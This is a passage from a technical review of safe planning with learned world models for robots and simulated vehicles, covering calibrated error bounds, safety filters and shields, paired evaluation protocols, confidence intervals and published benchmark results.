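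Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, limit the learned model's role more strictly. Their world model only ranks candidate plans. A separate check based on the robot's exact geometry, joint limits and braking distance decides which plans the robot may execute, regardless of their learned scores. This separation matters because the learned predictor still missed 14% of collisions in simulation. But the check relies on a conservative model of the robot and a reliable map of free space, and Zhong and colleagues exclude unexpected loads, blind spots and soft obstacles from any guarantee. Their method also requires hazards that can be described geometrically, so it does not cover spills.

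### What "probabilistically safe" means in practice

The designer chooses the chance that an error bound fails for one plan drawn under the same conditions as the calibration data. The accident rate per hour or per task can be lower than this, because most errors beyond the bound do not lead to a collision. It can also be higher, because the planner favours plans that prediction errors make look better than they are, and because the classifier or decoder can fail.

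Calibrated error rates stay close to their targets when the test conditions match the calibration conditions. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm tilt an opaque bottle that might contain rice. A shield compared the predicted chance of a spill with a threshold and stopped the arm if the prediction was higher. They set the threshold from 50 recorded spills so that the shield would miss 12% of them. In 50 new trials with a full bottle, it missed 14%. The conditions were close to ideal because the same policy produced the movements in calibration and testing, and the shield only accepted or rejected them. The experiment did not include a search for movements that the model would wrongly predict to be safe.

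The experiment also shows that calibration cannot make a poor model useful. One version of the shield had only a camera, which cannot show whether the bottle is full, and the other also had a touch sensor. Each missed 14% of the spills. When the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the version with touch allowed the movement in 60% of trials and the camera-only version in 18%.

When a planner uses search, an engineer should treat the conformal bound as a well-founded starting value for the safety buffer and then measure how often it fails. To do this, the engineer fixes the planner and its bounds, runs it in a simulator from new starts to new goals, executes each chosen plan to its end, and counts the plans in which the true state leaves the tube. If a tube with a 5% failure level fails for 20% of the chosen plans, the search is exploiting the model's errors, or the plans differ too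 much from the recordings. The engineer can enlarge the tube until the failure rate is acceptable, but this changes which plans the search selects, so the final setting needs a fresh set of test runs.

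## Comparing safe and nominal plans: how to test, and what safety costs

To measure how many violations the safe planner prevents and how many goals it gives up, an engineer has to run the nominal planner on the same tasks and compare the two episode by episode. Counting how often the true state leaves its tube shows only whether an error bound holds.

### A test protocol

1. Give both planners the same trained world model, search method, horizon and computing time. The nominal planner differs only in lacking the safety component.
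2. Fix each episode's start, goal, layout and random numbers with a seed, and run both planners on every seed.
3. Assign each episode exactly one outcome. It is a violation if the robot entered the failure set at any time, a success if the robot reached the goal without a violation, and incomplete otherwise.
4. Run the planner again with a reference filter that reads the true state from the simulator.
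5. Tabulate the outcomes in pairs, to see how many of the nominal planner's violations became successes and how many of its successes became incomplete.
6. Record the planning time, the time taken to reach the goal, and how often the filter intervened.

The rates are hard to interpret when a run can count as more than one outcome. In Li's simulation of a walking humanoid, the controller without a filter had a success rate of 55% and a collision rate of 49%. These add up to 104%, so some runs must have counted as both. *JEPA-Shield* gives each episode of its parking tasks exactly one outcome. An episode is unsafe if the vehicle collides, leaves the workspace or jackknifes. Otherwise, it is a success if the vehicle ends within 0.8 m and 15 degrees of its target, and a "safe failure" if it doesn't.

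Some layouts should have no hazards, so that every intervention is unnecessary. Li left a tenth of the scenes free of obstacles, and in the obstacle-free example the filtered robot walked almost the same path as the unfiltered one. Other layouts should have no safe route to the goal, so that an incomplete episode is the best possible outcome.

Researchers also have to decide what happens after a violation. Younger ends the episode, which cuts off any later reward and so favours the safer planner when rewards are compared. *SAFER* lets its simulated car keep driving and counts every collision, so one bad manoeuvre can add several collisions to the total. Either rule works if it applies to both planners, but results under different rules are not comparable.

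The length of an episode also affects the violation rate. In Younger's tests with a buffer of at least 0.1 m around the hazards, about two thirds of the violations happened in the first 300 of up to 1,000 steps. A test that stopped at step 300 would have missed the rest.

### Why paired episodes give narrower intervals

Some layouts are hard for every planner, so if two planners face different layouts, one may have fewer violations because its layouts were easier. Pairing the planners on the same layouts removes this difference.

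Let $b$ be the number of seeds on which only the nominal planner has a violation, and $c$ the number on which only the safe planner has one. Over $n$ seeds, the estimated reduction in the violation rate and its approximate standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\,b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}\,} .$$

Suppose the nominal planner has 25 violations in 100 episodes and the safe planner has 15. If the two sets of episodes are unrelated, the 95% interval for the reduction is about −1 to 21 percentage points, so the safe planner may be no safer. Now suppose the episodes are paired by seed and both planners fail on the same 13 seeds. Only the nominal planner fails on $b = 12$ seeds, and only the safe planner fails on $c = 2$. The interval is then about 3 to 17 points, so the paired data show a reduction.

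This simple formula is unreliable when violations are rare. Younger instead uses Newcombe's score interval for paired proportions, which stays accurate in that case. Intervals should also account for repeated runs on the same layout. *SAFER* runs each of 76 routes three times, with different traffic, and computes its intervals by resampling whole routes. Treating the 228 runs as independent would make the intervals too narrow, because a difficult junction affects all three runs on its route.

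### What zero violations prove

If the true violation rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no violations in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n} .$$

| Episodes without a violation | 95% upper bound on the violation rate |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% |
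| 96 | 3.1% |
| 288 | 1.0% |
| about 3,000 | 0.1% |

JEPA-Shield had no violations in 288 parking episodes, 96 in each of three settings. The 1.0% bound applies to the violation rate averaged over all three. Only 96 episodes used the tractor-trailer, so its bound is 3.1%. At a depot where such a vehicle parks 50 times a day, a 3.1% rate would mean about three violations every two days.

The calculation also assumes that the test episodes are sampled randomly from the conditions of use. The parking scenarios instead come from a designed benchmark, with equal numbers of forward and reverse manoeuvres and starting distances of 6.8 to 11.8 m. They contain no moving pedestrians, so the bound does not apply to a car park with people in it.

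### When safety raises the success rate

The table restates published results in terms of the three outcomes. The SLS² results come from Nath and colleagues, the trailer results from JEPA-Shield, and the maze results from Mootz and colleagues' tests of their filters. The maze rates cover only the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable.

| Task | Planner | Success | Violation | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
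| Cube, 35 episodes | Nominal | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | SLS² | 94% | 6% | 0% |
| Rope, 35 episodes | Nominal | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| | SLS² | 89% | 0% | 11% |
| Trailer parking, 96 episodes | JEPA-Shield without its shield | 60% | 34% | 5% |
| | JEPA-Shield | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Maze, 109 episodes | No filter | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| | Filter on the planner's latent state | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| | Filter on a separate safety encoder | 72% | 6% | 22% |
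| | Reference filter on the true state | 74% | 4% | 22% |

The definition of success can reverse the conclusion. Nath and colleagues also report how often the robot reached the goal, whether or not it broke the constraint on the way. By that measure, the safe planner raised success from 83% to 97% on Cube but lowered it from 100% to 89% on Rope. Yet the share of Rope episodes completed without touching the obstacle was 34 percentage points higher with the safe planner.

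If the nominal planner leaves no episodes incomplete, one equation describes when safety raises success. Let $S$ be its success rate and $V$ its violation rate. The safe planner turns a share $g$ of the violations into successes and loses a share $\ell$ of the successes, so

$$S_{\text{safe}} = (1-\ell)\,S + g\,V .$$

Success rises when $gV$ exceeds $\ell S$. Safety therefore helps most when violations are common under the nominal planner and the robot has another way to reach the goal. On Rope, successes rose from 19 to 31 of 35, so if both planners faced the same starts and goals, SLS² turned at least 12 of the 16 collisions into successes. In trailer parking, successes rose from 58 to 79. At most five of the 21 extra successes can come from episodes the nominal planner left incomplete, so the shield turned at least 16 of the 33 violations into successes.

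The other two parking settings show the same effect. With the shield, success rose from 75% to 84% for the car and from 84% to 99% for the car in the photorealistic environment. In one example from the trailer task, a planner that only penalised predicted violations jackknifed the trailer after 5.7 seconds, while JEPA-Shield avoided a violation with a longer manoeuvre, reversing, driving forward again and parking after 25.4 seconds.

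The change in violations is clear despite the small samples. On Rope, the nominal planner had 16 violations and SLS² had none, so all 16 differences favour SLS² however the runs are paired. If the planners were equally safe, the probability of a result this one-sided would be about 0.00003. The evidence on goals is much weaker. If the planners were equally good at reaching goals, the same test would give a probability of 12.5% for losing four of 35 goals on Rope and at least 6% for gaining five on Cube.

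The extra goals on Cube may come from differences in the search rather than from the safety constraint. For nominal planning on Cube, Nath and colleagues list a 15-step horizon and no sampled starting plan, while SLS² plans ten steps ahead and starts from an MPPI plan.

### Safety from the constraint and safety from the buffer

Nath and colleagues also ran SLS² with its constraints but without its tubes, keeping the other settings.

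| Share of episodes without a violation | Nominal | Constraint only | Constraint and tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube | 0% | 25–31% | 94% |
| Rope | 54% | 69–78% | 100% |

On Reacher, the constraint alone was enough. On Cube, most of the improvement came from the tubes, presumably because the planned path ran close to the height limit and small prediction errors took the gripper over it. The ranges cover two versions, with and without the rule that keeps plans near familiar latent states. That rule made no consistent difference. The version with it was slightly safer on Cube but less safe on Rope.

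The tubes also improved success in the parking tasks. The trailer parked successfully in 73% of episodes with the shield but no tubes, and in 82% with the full method. For the car, the rates were 78% and 84%. A wider buffer rules out some plans, but it can raise success when it prevents a violation that would have ended the attempt.

### Separating a closed route from an overcautious filter

A safe planner can fail to reach a goal because every route to it is unsafe or too long for the time limit, or because its filter rejects safe actions. Neither the success rate nor the violation rate shows which happened.

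The reference filter helps to separate them. Let $G$ be the share of goals reached with no filter, with the reference filter or with the learned filter. Then

$$G_{\text{none}} - G_{\text{learned}} = \underbrace{(G_{\text{none}} - G_{\text{ref}})}_{\text{cost of the constraint}} + \underbrace{(G_{\text{ref}} - G_{\text{learned}})}_{\text{cost of the learned filter}} .$$

In the maze, the planner reached 72% of the goals without a filter and 74% with the reference filter, so the constraint itself did not reduce the number of goals reached overall. With the filter on the planner's latent state, it reached 39%. That is 33 points lower than with no filter and 35 points lower than with the reference filter, so the whole loss comes from the learned filter. With the jointly trained filter, the planner reached only 32%. With the separate encoder, it reached 72%, two points below the reference.

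The first filter must have prevented the planner from reaching at least 46% of the goals it reached without the filter, and more if the filter also turned some violations into successes. With the separate encoder, the totals are equal at 72%, but the filter may still have stopped the planner in some episodes that were successful without it and rescued others that had ended in a contact. A table of paired outcomes would show whether this happened.

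The contact rates cover all 150 episodes, including the 41 in which the block stood between the start and the goal.

| Filter | Contact with a wall | Contact with the block | Episodes in which the filter braked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 11% | – |
| Planner's latent state | 1% | 3% | 79% |
| Joint training | 0% | 1% | 81% |
| Separate encoder | 6% | 1% | 57% |
| True state | 3% | 0% | 50% |

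(The last column again covers the 109 episodes with a reachable goal.)

Without a filter, the ball hit something in 48% of all episodes. The rate was 28% in episodes with a reachable goal, so the ball must have hit something in nearly all of the 41 others. With the separate encoder, only about four of those 41 ended in a contact. Much of the filter's benefit therefore comes from episodes in which the planner keeps trying to reach an impossible goal, and a benchmark with only solvable tasks would not measure that part of the benefit.

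The separate encoder's filter reached almost twice as many goals as the filter on the planner's latent state, but it allowed contacts in 7% of all episodes, compared with 4%. A designer who expects only light bumps against a wall would probably accept the extra contacts. If each contact could injure someone, the more restrictive latent-state filter would be better, but 4% would still be far too many.

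The reference filter receives the true positions, but it is still a trained classifier with the same calibration as the others. It stopped 22% of the episodes with a reachable goal, and some of those stops may be unnecessary. A better reference would copy the simulator's state, execute the proposed action followed by braking, and refuse the action only if this leads to a contact. This takes more computing time, but the test needs to run it only once per layout and planner.

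The safety level also affects how many safe actions the filter refuses. Mootz and colleagues measured this in the recorded data after recalibrating their filters to accept different shares of unsafe actions.

| Accepted share of unsafe actions | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's latent state | 67% | 30% | 4% |
| Separate encoder | 28% | 16% | 4% |
| True state | 60% | 26% | 5% |

The choice of encoder hardly matters at the 20% limit, but it does at stricter limits. Even with the true state, the classifier refuses 60% of safe actions at the strictest limit, so better perception alone would not solve the problem. These rates are for random actions and may be higher or lower for the actions the planner proposes. Mootz and colleagues ran the planner only at the 2% limit.

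### How wide to make the buffer

Younger varied the buffer around the hazards from 0 to 0.5 m while keeping the world model fixed. At each width, the planner that optimises from a sampled start ran 30 episodes on an easier course and 30 on a harder one. These results compare only buffer widths, because the planner must satisfy the barrier constraint even at zero width.

| Buffer | Violations, easier course | Violations, harder course |
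|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 57% | 37% |
| 0.1 m | – | 13% |
| 0.2 m | – | 13% |
| 0.5 m | 7% | 43% |

On the easier course, violations fell as the buffer grew. The return, which counts progress towards goals plus a bonus for each goal reached, peaked at 1.9 with a buffer of 0.1 m and fell to 0.6 at 0.5 m. A small buffer lets the robot survive longer and reach more goals. With a larger buffer, the robot has to take longer detours or stay away from goals near a hazard, and it survives only slightly longer.

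The harder course has more obstacles, and a wide buffer leaves little room between them. On the easier course, eight hazards with a radius of 0.2 m lie in an area of 3 × 3 m. With a 0.5 m buffer around each hazard, the resulting circles have a combined area of about 12 m², or 1.4 times the area of the course. The harder course has ten hazards and ten vases in 4 × 4 m, and their circles total about 35 m², or 2.2 times the area of the course. The circles overlap and extend over the edges, so some free space remains, but it may consist of small patches with no permitted route between them.

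The planner's output supports this explanation. As the buffer grew from 0 to 0.5 m, the share of steps on which the solver's final plan still broke the constraint rose from 1% to 12% on the easier course and from 0% to 26% on the harder one. A robot that is already inside several buffers can move away from one obstacle and towards another, so a wider buffer can lead to more real contacts. On the harder course with the widest buffer, the average return was negative, which means the robot lost more ground than it gained.

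The samplers followed the same curves, so the optimiser does not explain the pattern. But the steady improvement on the easier course is an exception. On five of the six world models that Younger trained for the two courses, violations were lowest with a buffer of 0.1 or 0.2 m. Each rate also comes from few episodes. The 7% is two violations in 30 episodes (95% interval 2 to 21%), and the rise on the harder course is from four violations to 13.

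An engineer can choose the buffer width by running such a sweep on layouts as crowded as those where the robot will work. The engineer should then measure the violation rate at that width on a different set of layouts, since the best of five noisy results will tend to look better than it is.

### A comparison on simulated roads

The system in *SAFER* plans with MPPI in the driving simulator CARLA. It receives a simplified overhead view of the road, taken from the simulator's own data, so the test does not cover camera perception errors. One version of the planner maximises predicted reward, and a second maximises predicted reward minus a penalty for the predicted probability of a collision. Both use the same world model and are tested on the same 76 routes with the same three traffic seeds.

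The first version's reward already falls after a collision, so it is not a purely nominal planner, and the experiment measures the benefit of a separate collision penalty. The last two columns show later versions, one that continued to train on its own driving and one that also received new training data with more pedestrians.

| | Reward only | With collision penalty | After training on its own driving | With more pedestrian data |
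|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with pedestrians per 100 km | 20.6 | 12.7 | 8.8 | 5.5 |
| Collisions with vehicles per 100 km | 31.7 | 28.3 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Routes completed | 92% | 95% | 93% | 89% |
| Routes completed without a collision | 38% | 50% | 58% | 62% |
| Episodes that ended because the car was blocked | 7% | 5% | 7% | 11% |

The penalty reduced collisions without making the car get stuck more often. It raised the driving score, which combines route completion with deductions for infractions, from 0.62 to 0.70. The paired 95% interval for the gain is 0.03 to 0.13. The last version had the lowest collision rates, but its caution left it blocked in 11% of the episodes, and its driving score was not significantly higher than the previous version's.

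Even this version had a collision about every 5 km, and the predictor behind the penalty did not predict most of them. On recorded collisions from the training data, the original predictor put the probability of a collision within the next 1.6 seconds above 50% in at least 95% of cases when the impact was one second away. The final system's predictor did so before only 4% of the system's own collisions with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians. A planner avoids the collisions that its model predicts, so the remaining ones are mostly those the model misses. A predictor can therefore give much less protection once a planner uses it than its accuracy on recorded accidents suggests.

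### Computing time and standing still

For SLS², allowing for model error adds little computation to a planner that already has constraints. One step took 0.36 seconds on Reacher and Cube and 0.65 seconds on Rope. Without the tubes, a step took the same time on Reacher, about 4% less on Cube and 9% less on Rope. Nath and colleagues report no times for the nominal planner in these tests, so the total time that safety adds is unknown.

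All these times are too long for real-time control at the rate of the recordings. Reacher's steps last 0.02 seconds and Rope's 0.05 seconds, so planning takes 18 and 13 times as long as the motion it controls. A simulator can pause during planning, but a real vehicle moving at 1.5 m/s, the top speed in *JEPA-Shield*, would travel almost 1 m in 0.65 seconds. The test should therefore delay each action by the measured planning time. Some systems are already fast enough, such as the planner in *SAFER*, which replans ten times a second on one GPU, including its collision penalty. *JEPA-Shield* gives no planning times.

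In the CARLA comparison, collision rates alone would not have shown how often TD-MPC2 stood still. Trained on the same data as SAFER, it hit pedestrians 5.6 times per 100 km, compared with SAFER's 5.5, but it was blocked in 53% of its episodes and completed only 43% of the routes. Filters and shields also increased stalling, as UNISafe did. The share of incomplete episodes rose from 5% to 18% in trailer parking and from 0% to between 22% and 68% in the maze.

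The time limit affects which episodes count as incomplete. The maze allows 60 actions, and the road test ends after 90 seconds without progress. A robot that makes a slow detour may need only a longer limit, but one that keeps braking in response to the same proposed action will never finish. Running some incomplete episodes for twice as long would distinguish the two cases and is easy to do in a simulator.

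### Weak baselines and small samples

Comparisons with other published methods are harder to interpret than those with the nominal version of the same planner, because a method can fail for reasons unrelated to safety. In the parking benchmark, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel never succeeded with the car or the trailer in the two simpler environments. LeWorldModel's success rate when planning towards a goal image fell from nearly 100% for goals about 1 m away to about 30% at 2.4 m, and the parking tasks start at least 6.8 m from the goal. JEPA-Shield's large lead over these planners therefore mostly reflects how it represents the goal.

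A safety baseline can also fail because it has been adapted to a task it was not designed for. Nath and colleagues built a version of the latent safety filter for their own world models. It was safe in every Reacher episode but in no Cube episode. On Rope, it avoided the obstacle in 37% of episodes, compared with 54% for the unfiltered nominal planner. A working filter should not make the planner less safe, so the filter's value function had evidently not learned which states were unsafe, as Nath and colleagues also conclude. The result shows that this adaptation failed, but it is only weak evidence that tubes are better than filters in general.

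Strong baselines can perform well without searching for a plan at run time. DreamerV3, trained on the same driving data as SAFER, achieved a driving score of 0.82 against SAFER's 0.80, a difference that is not significant, and hit pedestrians only 1.1 times per 100 km. A designer should therefore check whether search is worth the extra computation before adding a safety component to it.

The number of episodes limits what most of these tests can detect. An unpaired test needs about 200 episodes per planner to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the violation rate from 20% to 10%. Pairing reduces that number if both planners fail on many of the same layouts. With 35 episodes, only very large differences are detectable.

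Running more episodes on the same trained model does not measure how much the result depends on that model. Mootz and colleagues trained one world model and three versions of the separate encoder. Younger trained one model for each combination of task and settings. A researcher with a fixed budget should train several world models, run fewer episodes on each, and compute the interval by resampling models as well as layouts.
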